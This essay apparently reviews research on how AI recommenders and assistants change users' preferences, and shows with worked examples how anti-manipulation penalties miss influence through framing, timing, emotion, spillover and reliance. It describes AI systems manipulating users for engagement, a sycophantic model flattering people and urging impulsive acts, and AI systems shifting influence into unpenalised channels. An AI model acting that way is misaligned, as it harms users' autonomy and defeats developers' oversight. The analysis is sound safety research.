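# Influence channels left out of models of how AI interaction changes human preferences

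## Preference change, influence and the anti-manipulation penalty

Recommender systems rank the videos, posts and products that people see online. AI assistants, most of them now built on large language models, answer questions, give advice and increasingly carry out tasks. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that Google was adding a "Task mode" to its Gemini assistant to telephone businesses, analyse utility bills and complete purchases. Developers commonly tune such systems to please their users and judge success by ratings, clicks or continued use. This works well enough as long as people's preferences stay the same. But preferences change with age, company, mood and experience, and a system that someone consults every day is a good part of that experience. The system can raise its score by finding what people want, but also by shifting their wants toward things that are easier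 to supply.

One family of proposals tries to remove an AI system's incentive to shift people's preferences. The developer trains a model to predict how a person's preferences will change, then lowers the system's score based on the predicted change. Whether this protects people depends on the model's inputs, and most published models include only the items a person saw. People also respond to how and when something is presented, their mood, their friends, and how much they have come to rely on the system.

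### How changing a person's wants can pay

Suppose Ruth uses an assistant to choose her evening reading, compare things she plans to buy and plan her weekends. She likes long works of history, buys little, and spends Saturdays walking in the hills with friends. The assistant's weekly score is her satisfaction with its suggestions, out of ten. Good new histories are scarce and the weather is unreliable, so it scores six. It could score nine if she preferred serial thrillers, gadgets and evenings in, but changing her preferences would take four weeks of slightly unwelcome suggestions, each week scoring four. Over five weeks, changing her preferences earns 25 points and leaving them alone earns 30. From the seventh week, changing them gives the higher total, and over twelve weeks it earns 88 points against 72.

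The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. This outcome can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the total. Over a long enough period, the behaviour that raised it most is the one that changed Ruth, and if asked at the end, she would truthfully say she was satisfied.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Training usually gives a system one fixed reward function. They use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state": her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates an outcome. A recommender that maximises engagement then maximises the sum of R_θ(t) over all time steps t, so each step is rated according to the person's cognitive state at that step. In their toy example,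 a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure has a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it. Each later exposure has a reward of +100 because he has become a believer and wants more, and from the third step onward exposure is the best policy. They also prove a theorem for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy over a sufficiently long horizon changes the person. Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent all such influence, because some of it raises reward immediately, as when clickbait gets a click now and loses the person's trust later.

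Companies already use rewards of roughly this kind. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta refined the chat models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight publicly released versions beat the version they replaced in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on depth of engagement. Meta selected training examples partly by the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In an earlier Meta project, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded a model for replies likely to draw a heart emoji, partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active a week later. Hearts rose by 28% in the most strongly optimised version. The model's tone became "positive and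 bubbly", and heavy optimisation also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of GPT-4o for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Users in the trial had liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it.

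None of these projects measured whether users' preferences changed, so they show only that the reward exists and that training responds to it. They also reward the next reaction or the next few minutes, whereas Ruth's assistant needed weeks. That gap may be narrower than it looks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders, and that this outer loop may favour slow strategies even when each round of training optimises only for the next step.

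### The penalty and its point of reference

A preference dynamics model predicts how a person's preferences will change after an interaction with an AI system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained one on records of recommendations and choices, and tested it on simulated users, programs that stand in for people when developers train or test a system. An anti-manipulation penalty is a term in the system's objective that lowers its score according to the preference change attributed to it. In its simplest form:

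score = satisfaction − λ × distance (predicted preferences, reference preferences)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for changing someone's preferences. If the model predicts Ruth's move to thrillers and gadgets, and λ makes the penalty for that move 20 points, the assistant that changes her preferences ends the twelve weeks with 68 points, while the one that leaves them alone has 72. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, prefer limits to penalties. They propose an "influence budget" for the total divergence over a period, plus a cap on the divergence at any one step, to restrict how far and how fast a system can push someone.

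Measuring preference change requires a baseline, known as the reference preferences. The obvious candidate is Ruth's initial preferences, but by that measure, taking up the cello would count as damage. Worse, a system that serves only her initial preferences may act to keep them from changing, long after she would have moved on. A second candidate is the preferences she would have developed without the system. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses this baseline to define influence as making someone's preferences evolve differently than they would under a policy of doing nothing. A company can estimate the baseline by randomly keeping some people, called a holdout group, away from the system and comparing their preferences with those of users. But a person's preferences may develop poorly without the system, and this baseline counts any improvement as deviation. Ruth's final preferences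 would not work as a safeguard, because by week twelve she approves of the influence that shaped them.

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives built on choices like these. All eight either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. That is sensible, but it leaves the hard judgement to whoever picks the baseline. Even with a well-chosen baseline, the penalty depends on a predicted distance, which is only as good as the model that predicts it.

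### Routes of influence besides content

A channel is a route by which a system's behaviour changes what a person wants, believes or chooses. The most familiar channel is content, meaning which items or facts the person sees, apart from their wording, timing and setting. An unmodelled channel affects real people but is not an input to the preference dynamics model. Six possible unmodelled channels are relevant here.

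Framing is how the same content is worded and presented. The assistant can describe the same walk to Ruth as a four-hour climb or as a morning in the open air. Kanwal and Tran recall the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. Timing is when a suggestion arrives; for example, a gadget offer might come late on payday. Emotional state covers both moods the system causes and moods it waits for. People judge risks and delays differently when they are hungry or aroused.

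The other three channels extend beyond the exchange. Spillover is influence on people who did not use the system, passed on by those who did. For example, Ruth's friends hear about the thrillers, and some start staying in on Saturdays too. Effects outside the platform are changes in her life that the assistant sets off but that don't appear in its records. If she drops the walking group, she may grow lonelier and want more evenings with a screen for that reason alone. Reliance is how far a person lets the assistant's judgement replace her own or other people's. As it grows, the same suggestion may influence her more.

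The categories overlap. A late-night offer uses both timing and tiredness, and a lost friendship could count under two headings. The distinction between content and framing matters more, because some theories assign the two to different parties. Kanwal and Tran separate the system's action from the "interaction structure", meaning how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. In their scheme, the algorithm chooses the action and the designers set the structure, although the system may take presentation into account when predicting the consequences of its actions. This is a fair description of a feed with a fixed layout. But an assistant that writes its own sentences chooses the content and the framing together, and its designers have much less control over the framing.

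### When influence is manipulation

Influence is any change in Ruth that would not have happened without the assistant. Manipulation is narrower and has no generally accepted definition. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues characterises it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive to influence exists if influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training. This axis is the easiest to analyse in advance, because one can diagram the training setup and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person's state, to the reward. But a system may lack the data or capacity to exploit an incentive, and a system with no incentive could still do something manipulative by accident. Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. In the paper's sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand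 the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective, which doesn't imply consciousness. There is no agreed test for such planning yet.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. The paper calls the influence persuasion if Ruth knows about it and meaningfully agrees, and coercion if she knows but does not agree. Few people understand how any recommender works, so under a loose definition almost everything a recommender does is covert. Judging harm requires a comparison with how Ruth would otherwise have fared, so the dispute over baselines applies here too. It is also unclear whether manipulation must be harmful. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form relies on people's inertia but may do a great deal of good.

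*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. On this account, manipulation always involves "process harm", a wrong done to the person's deliberation. It also involves "outcome harm" if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

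By these definitions, "anti-manipulation penalty" is a generous name, because the penalty restrains influence in general in the hope of catching manipulation too. It measures only the distance between two sets of preferences, so the assistant is penalized for an honest argument that wins Ruth over but not for a deceitful attempt that fails to move her.

The problem with that hope is that much influence is welcome. According to the 2023 paper, almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and a program that orders mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not. People can also ask to be influenced. Kanwal and Tran even call preference influence "neither bad nor avoidable". The six channels can be used in welcome ways too. A reminder that comes at the right hour uses timing, and a doctor who chooses gentle words uses framing. The objection to an unmodelled channel is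 therefore that the penalty leaves out any change made through it, whether that change did Ruth good or harm.

### Missing inputs and other model errors

A preference dynamics model can be wrong for many reasons, but the term "unmodelled channel" covers only missing inputs. Suppose the model receives the list of items the assistant suggested but not the wording of the suggestions. If two weeks have the same list and the same choices but different wording, the model makes the same prediction for both, even if Ruth develops a new taste in only one of them. More records of the same kind will not help, because they also leave out the wording.

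A model that receives the assistant's wording can still be working far from its training data, for example if it learned from an older assistant that wrote curt lists and the new one writes long, warm messages. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues acknowledges this risk, since a new recommender produces histories that the model never met in training, and suggests that data from many different recommenders may reduce it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism for learned rewards in general. It splits the learned reward into a part that tracks what people find acceptable and a spurious part that was only correlated with it in the training data. If that correlation no longer holds after release, optimisation can push the system toward outputs that score highly on the spurious part but are no more acceptable than before.

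A model can also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate assistants whose estimate of a user's values moves a fixed fraction of the way toward her current values at each update. If her values change once and then stay fixed, the estimate still lags by about 35% of the change after ten updates when the fraction is a tenth, and by about 0.1% when it is a half. In their simulation, the assistant meanwhile pulls the user's values back toward its outdated estimate. The assistants model what a person values now rather than how her values will change, but a preference dynamics model that nobody retrains can become outdated in much the same way.

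These errors have different remedies. Varied data helps a model that is far from its data, recent data helps one that is out of date, and a missing input has to be recorded. In practice, the errors can mask one another. If past assistants used warm wording mostly for thrillers, a model without wording as an input will attribute the effect of the wording to the thrillers. Its predictions will look sound until a new assistant uses the same warm wording to sell gadgets. Recent and varied records would correct the effect attributed to thrillers, but the penalty would still not account for wording.

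## What published models of preference change take as input

Most published models of preference change have only a few inputs. All of them include the items a person was shown, and some include little else. The fullest example is the 2022 model by Carroll and colleagues, who trained it on the kind of records that platforms keep and then based an anti-manipulation penalty on it.

### A model learned from slates and choices

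In the 2022 setup, a recommender shows a person a slate, which is a list of items presented together. She picks one item, and her preferences may change before the next slate. Each record holds ten slates and the choice she made from each, but no wording, no time of day and no other facts about her.

The model represents items and preferences as lists of numbers, and an item's value to a person is the dot product of the two lists. In the experiments, each list had two numbers, and every preference and item was a point on a circle. The value is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the item matches the preference exactly, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they are opposite.

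Preferences don't appear in the records, so the model has to infer them from choices. For that it needs a choice model, a rule for how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues assume this one:

probability of choosing an item ∝ (its share of the slate) × e^(β × its value)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they value most. The paper treats the choice rule as known, because learning it together with the preferences seemed too hard. The standard methods for learning both at once assume that preferences change linearly and that the number of hidden variables is known. Even when the choice rule is known, different beliefs about someone's preferences can imply the same choices. In the paper's tests, a moderately wrong rule did little harm, and a worse one did more. Earlier simulations assumed much more. Krueger and colleagues, for example, wrote the whole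 process of preference change by hand in their simulation of content recommendation.

The rule has no variable for how an item is presented. If Ruth picks a thriller because the assistant described it warmly, the rule can account for her choice only by which items were on the slate, her taste or chance.

The learned part is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. It estimates the person's preferences at the next step from the slates and choices so far. The choice rule combines this estimate with the next slate to predict a choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Training used 7,500 of 10,000 generated sequences, each ten steps long, and the rest were kept for checking. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a slate from that recommender is presented to the model, a choice is drawn from the model's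 prediction, and both are added to the history before the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of preferences.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Each one expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current slate, and drifts toward tastes that such slates would satisfy. Only the slate triggers this drift, so the transformer received every outside cause of preference change in the simulation. The experiments therefore tested whether a network can learn preference dynamics when no input is missing.

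The paper acknowledges part of this gap. It expects real people's preferences to change through other beliefs too, such as beliefs about the world, and says that capturing this might take much more, and more diverse, data. Such data would help when the items themselves change the beliefs, as when a run of news stories makes someone fearful, but not when the change comes from a tone that the data doesn't record.

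### The penalised objective and its results

Carroll and colleagues use two sets of reference preferences. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have developed with a recommender that showed random slates. They measure distance by asking how much more she values the items she chose than she would have valued them under the reference preferences. If V is the value of the chosen item under the preferences named in brackets, the score for one step is:

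score = V(current) − a × [V(current) − V(initial)] − b × [V(current) − V(natural)]

The numbers a and b set the size of the penalty. Collecting the terms gives:

score = (1 − a − b) × V(current) + a × V(initial) + b × V(natural)

So the penalty in effect rewards the recommender for items the person would also have valued under her initial and natural preferences. The experiments gave all three values equal weight, which corresponds to setting a and b to one third.

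Some recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users, a setup called oracle training. Others were trained on the transformer's imitation of those users, since a company could rarely let an untested system train on real people. The table shows the totals when the recommenders were tested on the original simulated users. "Long-horizon" recommenders maximise the total over all steps, and the "short-sighted" one maximises only the next step.

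| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty, oracle training | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, oracle training | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty, oracle training | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on the imitation | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
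| Long-horizon, with penalty, trained on the imitation | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove most users to one region of the circle, where they chose more predictably, which raised engagement. They ended up enjoying items that they would on balance have disliked with their natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that the paper calls slight. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive than it looks because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

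The penalised recommender trained on the imitation scored 15.52, almost as much as the one trained on the original users, while its unpenalised counterpart scored 3.36. A learned model was thus good enough to train against, at least when it had all the relevant inputs.

The transformer was less reliable at evaluating recommenders. It estimated the sum for the penalised recommender at 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but the sum for the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of that error was in the value under natural preferences, which it estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly because the difference between them was so large. But its error was larger for the recommender that changed people most, even though no input was missing. One likely reason is that its training records came from recommenders that chose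 slates more or less at random, quite unlike this one.

### What the two added terms register

Both added terms depend on which item the person chose. They use her initial and natural preferences, which are fixed by definition, whatever the system does to her current ones.

Suppose that Ruth's initial taste points at histories, that it would have stayed there without the assistant, and that thrillers lie 60 degrees away. By that taste, a history is worth 1 to her and a thriller 0.5. If the assistant leaves her taste alone and she reads a history, the equally weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it turns her taste fully toward thrillers and she reads a thriller, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The added terms reflect the change because she chose a different item.

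In a week with no new histories, Ruth reads a thriller either way. With a plain description, her taste stays where it was and the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. With a description that turns her taste fully toward thrillers, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Her taste moves by 60 degrees, as before, but the score rises because her engagement increases while the added terms stay the same. In the version of the formula with distances, the penalty also grows, but it offsets only two thirds of the extra engagement, however the system obtained it. Influence that makes people more engaged with the same items therefore raises the score whenever a and b add up to less than 1. Larger values would prevent this, but would also remove any reward for pleasing Ruth as she is now.

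Wording can also change which item she picks. Suppose both kinds of book are available, and a warm description leads the real Ruth to take the thriller. The added terms, calculated from her actual choice, would fall from 2 to 1. In training, however, a simulated user makes the choices. If the simulated Ruth has no input for wording, she takes the history however the books are described, and the terms stay at 2. The penalty covers this influence only if the simulated user responds to wording as a real person would.

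The formula has two further gaps. Its preferences concern items on the platform, so it leaves out Ruth's fading wish to spend Saturdays in the hills, unless the assistant's suggestions include walks. The natural preferences also depend on what is randomised. A real platform that randomised its slates would presumably keep sending the same notifications at the same hours and in the same tone, and any change in preferences those notifications caused would count as natural.

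### Models with fewer or different inputs

Dean and Morgenstern, in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study an even simpler model, in which people grow fonder of what they like and more averse to what they dislike. Preferences and items are again points on a circle, or on a sphere in more dimensions. After each recommendation:

new preferences ∝ old preferences + η × (value of the item) × item

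The number η sets the size of the step. If Ruth's taste is 60 degrees from an item and η is 0.5, seeing the item once reduces the angle to about 49 degrees. If she dislikes the item, its value is negative and the same rule moves her taste away from it.

A system needs very little knowledge to exploit this rule. Dean and Morgenstern show that it can recommend one item repeatedly, watch the ratings for a while, and switch to the opposite item if they are negative. The person's taste then converges on whichever item the system settles on, and the ratings approach the maximum. They also show that a suitably random mix of items can keep preferences where they started. This is a safeguard within the model, but the item shown is the only influence modeled, so the result doesn't cover a system that varies the items while pushing in one direction through its tone.

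*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can resist recommendations by not clicking on them. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. If a person clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her latest opinion and the recommended item. If she doesn't, it is an average of the first two alone. For example, the weights might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a person might start at −1, wholly against some proposal, while the platform keeps recommending articles at +1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.25, mildly in favour. If she clicks less and less until she stops, it returns to −1.

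The return depends on the assumption that, away from the platform, outside factors draw people back to their initial opinions. This follows psychological work on how people return to a baseline after temporary changes. But it means that outside life can only undo the system's influence, so the model cannot represent the loneliness that would push Ruth further from where she started if she dropped her walking group.

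*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds other people to the model. It replaces the weight on the person's own latest opinion with a weight on her neighbours' opinions, which influence her whether or not she clicks. With the same weights as before, a person who never clicks but listens to one friend, who has always clicked and now stands at 0.25, settles at 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The single-person model would miss this shift and leave her at −1, because she consumed nothing. The weights are invented, and field studies would have to measure how large spillover is among real people. The paper's comparison of related work includes eight earlier models of how recommendations change opinions, three of which have a social network.

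Large language models make it possible to give simulated users many more inputs. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) tests recommenders with simulated users, each with an age, an occupation and a personality that a language model inferred from a real person's ratings. The simulated user reads captions describing the emotional tone and appeal of each item's thumbnail image, draws on a record of how other people rated related items, and estimates its own fatigue and emotional state before deciding whether to click, turn the page or leave. Given equal numbers of films that the real person had and had not rated, the simulated users told them apart with 79% accuracy, against 69% for the best earlier system. Their behaviour also tracked the results of 55 live experiments on food recommendations more closely than the behaviour of earlier simulated users did.

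This is the longest list of inputs among these models, but the fatigue and emotion are a language model's guesses about an imaginary person. The evidence that they help is that another language model, GPT-4o, judged the resulting behaviour more human. The tests cover clicks, ratings and page views, so they don't show that the simulated users' tastes change over weeks as people's do, which a preference dynamics model has to predict.

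### An economic model of surface appeal

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) treats surface appeal as a separate variable. A platform offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive look or a hidden cost stops the user from noticing that they are bad. Gloss wears off at random at rate ρ, after which bad news can reach her. She reasons correctly from what she sees, so the longer she goes without bad news, the more confident she becomes that the product is good. The platform charges as much as she believes the product is worth.

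The model compares a world in which nobody knows which products are glossy, meaning bad but attractive at first, with one in which the platform knows because AI lets it learn from the behaviour of similar users. The user's only mistake is not realising that the platform has this knowledge. If gloss wears off quickly, the platform avoids glossy products because the user will soon find out that they are bad, and she benefits from the platform's knowledge. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform prefers to sell glossy products, and she is worse off than if nobody knew which ones they were. A wider range of products then makes things worse for her, because it gives the platform more glossy ones to choose from.

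To see where the loss comes from, suppose half of all products are bad, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. As the user keeps buying a glossy product without hearing anything bad, her belief that it is good rises from one half toward two thirds. The price rises with her belief, so she ends up paying about 0.67 for a worthless product.

Because the model separates appearance from content, it can show that the harm depends on how long the appearance misleads, which a model of content alone could not. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that a platform could measure gloss from the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar users. But their model is purely theoretical and covers only part of what an assistant can do. In the model, the user's belief about a product changes while her tastes stay fixed. Gloss is also a property of the product, so the platform can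 choose among glossy products but cannot add gloss to a dull one, as an assistant can by writing a better description.

The table compares the inputs of these models. "Moment" means the hour or day when something reaches the person, not the order of events.

| Model | Content | Wording or look | Moment | Emotion | Other people | Outside events | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Slates and choices | No | No | No | No | No | No |
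| Dean and Morgenstern | Item shown | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, single user | Item and click | No | No | No | No | Only as a pull back to the initial opinion | Fixed weight |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, social network | Item and click | No | No | No | Neighbours' opinions | Only as a pull back to the initial opinion | Fixed weight |
| Bougie and Watanabe | Items and past ratings | Captions of thumbnails | No | Guessed by a language model | Other users' ratings | No | No |
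| Acemoglu and colleagues | Product and price | Glossiness | No | No | No | No | No |

The columns for timing and reliance are empty or nearly so. None of the models has an input for the moment a message arrives, although platforms record to the second when they send one. Reliance appears at most as a constant. In the opinion models, the weight on the recommended item determines how far a person follows the system, so growing reliance would mean that this weight rises with use. The effect could be considerable. If the weight in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to 0.7, with 0.15 each for the initial and latest opinions, the person who always clicks settles at about 0.65 instead of 0.25.

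### A cognitive state with room for everything

One published framework, the dynamic reward Markov decision process of Carroll and colleagues (2024), could represent every input in the table. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which an agent acts step by step, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. In the extended version, the reward function can vary with the person's cognitive state. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.

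All the channels fit into this framework. The wording of a message can be part of the action, the time of day part of the outside state, and loneliness or trust in the assistant part of the cognitive state. But the framework doesn't specify which of these matter. The paper assumes that the cognitive states and their dynamics are known, but says that in practice a designer would have to learn them and decide what counts as a cognitive state.

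The paper's working definition of a reward function leaves that decision open. It defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her in her present condition. If the technique cannot separate taste from hunger, hunger becomes part of the reward. The paper calls it debatable whether a person's reward function has changed when she doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten.

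The paper also sketches how one might learn everything from data. One would gather a large and varied group of people, learn one reward function for everyone in the same cognitive state, and estimate the transitions from records of how people moved between states. This works only if someone can already observe each person's cognitive state, which requires knowing what to measure. The closest existing procedure that the paper cites is the 2022 model, which inferred the state from slates and choices.

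The description can also omit the variable that separates help from harm. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob and his conspiracy theories with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to push her to exercise, but is glad of it once she gets going. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, yet many people would approve of the push and object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues consider expanding the description to include whatever accounts for the difference, but doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people in practice.

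### Why the inputs stay narrow

Recommenders store what they showed and what people picked, since they need both to make the next recommendation. Carroll and colleagues limited their model to these records so that a company could apply the method to data it already has. They worked with simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the model's estimates against them.

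Better data on real people would require experiments. Bougie and Watanabe describe live tests of recommenders as costly, laborious and ethically fraught, and give this as a reason for simulating users. Studying preference change adds a further difficulty, because researchers would have to expose people to a manipulative system to learn how they respond to it. Carroll and colleagues mention the risk of harm from collecting data with unsafe recommenders.

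Computation is a smaller obstacle, but it is another reason to keep the list of inputs short. The 2022 recommenders chose among six kinds of slate and trained in under half an hour on a laptop. Adding three possible wordings and four times of day would turn those six choices into 72 possible actions, and the records would need examples of each for people with different tastes and histories.

Privacy is the hardest constraint, because the missing inputs are mostly more personal than a list of clicks. Someone would have to record Ruth's mood, her friendships and her trust in the assistant before a model could include them. Bougie and Watanabe left names and gender out of their simulation for privacy reasons, and had a language model guess people's personalities partly because such details are hard to obtain. Collecting these details to protect people is also risky, because a company that measured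 Ruth's loneliness to keep its assistant from exploiting it could use the same data to exploit it. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, knowing which products are glossy makes the platform more profitable, and when the gloss lasts, the platform gains by making users worse off.

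## Why an unmodelled channel costs the agent nothing

If a preference dynamics model has no input for the wording or timing of a message, a penalty calculated from it can't depend on either. An AI system trained under that penalty therefore loses nothing by influencing people through wording or timing, however heavy the penalty is.

### A worked example with content and framing

Suppose Ruth's assistant can move her taste toward thrillers by listing more of them or by describing them more warmly. Let c be the shift it causes through content and f the shift it causes through framing, so that her taste moves by c + f in total. Each unit of shift earns the assistant 10 points of later satisfaction. Pushing also has a price, because Ruth dislikes lists full of unfamiliar books and descriptions that gush, and her annoyance grows with the square of the push:

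reward = 10(c + f) − c² − f²

Adding a little more content adds 10 points per unit to the assistant's score and subtracts 2c points per unit, so the score rises until c = 5. The same reasoning gives f = 5, and Ruth's taste shifts by 10.

Next, we subtract a penalty equal to the square of the shift. If the preference dynamics model predicts the whole shift, the penalty is (c + f)². The best c satisfies 10 − 2c − 2(c + f) = 0. The condition for f is the same with c and f swapped, so both equal 1.67 and the total shift is 3.33.

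If content is the model's only input, the model predicts a shift of c, and the penalty is c². The best c satisfies 10 − 2c − 2c = 0, which gives 2.5. The penalty doesn't include f, so the best f still satisfies 10 − 2f = 0, and framing stays at 5. Ruth's taste shifts by 7.5, while the predicted shift is 2.5.

Multiplying this penalty by λ gives c = 5/(1 + λ), which approaches zero as λ grows, but f stays at 5 for every λ. The last column of the table shows the reward minus the square of the true shift, which is the score each outcome would get under a complete penalty.

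| Penalty | c | f | True shift | Shift predicted from content alone | Reward minus (true shift)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −50 |
| (c + f)² | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| c² | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| 10c² | 0.45 | 5 | 5.45 | 0.45 | −0.4 |
| Prohibitive on c | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An incomplete penalty is still better than none here, but even a prohibitive one only brings the last column to zero, the same figure as for an assistant that doesn't influence Ruth at all. The prediction also becomes more misleading as the penalty grows. At 10c², the true shift is twelve times the predicted one, and a developer who tracked only the prediction would think the problem was nearly solved.

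These results hold for an assistant that maximises only its penalised reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a system whose behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on aims it has internalised from its designer. If Ruth's assistant gave equal weight to the incomplete penalty and the complete one, f would fall to 2.73 and the total shift would fall to 4.55.

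### When a penalty on content increases framing

In the example, the penalty on content leaves framing where it was. It pushes influence into the hidden channel only if less content makes framing more profitable. Diminishing returns have this effect, since moving Ruth further adds little once she already loves thrillers:

reward = 10(c + f) − ½(c + f)² − c² − f²

Without a penalty, the best c satisfies 10 − (c + f) − 2c = 0, so c and f are both 2.5 and the total shift is 5. If a prohibitive penalty reduces c to zero, the condition for f becomes 10 − f − 2f = 0, so f rises to 3.33. The assistant makes up for some of the lost shift through framing, but the total still falls from 5 to 3.33.

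Whether Ruth is better off depends on how harmful each kind of influence is. Framing rises by 0.83 while content falls by 2.5, so total harm rises only if a unit of framing does more than three times the harm of a unit of content. If a unit of content counts as 1, total harm falls from 7.5 to 6.67 when framing is twice as harmful, and rises from 15 to 16.67 when it is five times as harmful. Framing may well be worse per unit, since Ruth can check which books are on a list more easily than she can notice a slant in their descriptions, but a factor of three is a lot to assume without measurements. The threshold is lower when returns diminish faster. If the ½ in the formula becomes k/2, the threshold becomes 1 + 2/k, which is 1.5 for k = 4 and always above 1.

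When channels share a fixed budget, a penalty on one can shift all of its influence to another. Suppose that, with the original reward, Ruth's limited attention keeps c + f at 4 or below. Without a penalty, c and f are both 2. A prohibitive penalty on content lowers c to 0 and raises f to 4. The total is unchanged, so harm rises if framing is even slightly more harmful than content.

Content and framing can also reinforce each other, because a warm description of thrillers does little if the list contains none. With a term cf added to the original reward, both pushes are 10 when there is no penalty, and a prohibitive penalty on content cuts the framing push to 5. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) restates the definitions from economics, in which two activities are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements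 if it lowers that cost. A penalty on content therefore increases framing if the two are substitutes and reduces it if they are complements.

### Incentives when some work goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. A principal, such as an employer, sets the pay of an agent who divides effort among several tasks, but the principal can measure only some of them. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

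If teaching basic skills and teaching thinking skills are substitutes, the principal can encourage the unmeasured one only by paying less for the measured one. When the tests are perfectly accurate, the best rate of pay for basic skills in the model is:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching one rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking skills rises with effort on them. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 6 rather than 10. If the tasks are complements and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 14.

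Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, she should pay a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to focus only on being punctual.

The same reasoning applies to an anti-manipulation penalty, although a penalty discourages a harmful activity and a wage encourages a useful one. Here the measured task is restraint in content, and the unmeasured task is restraint in framing. If the two channels are substitutes and framing is much more harmful, the best penalty on content is smaller than it would be if content were the only channel.

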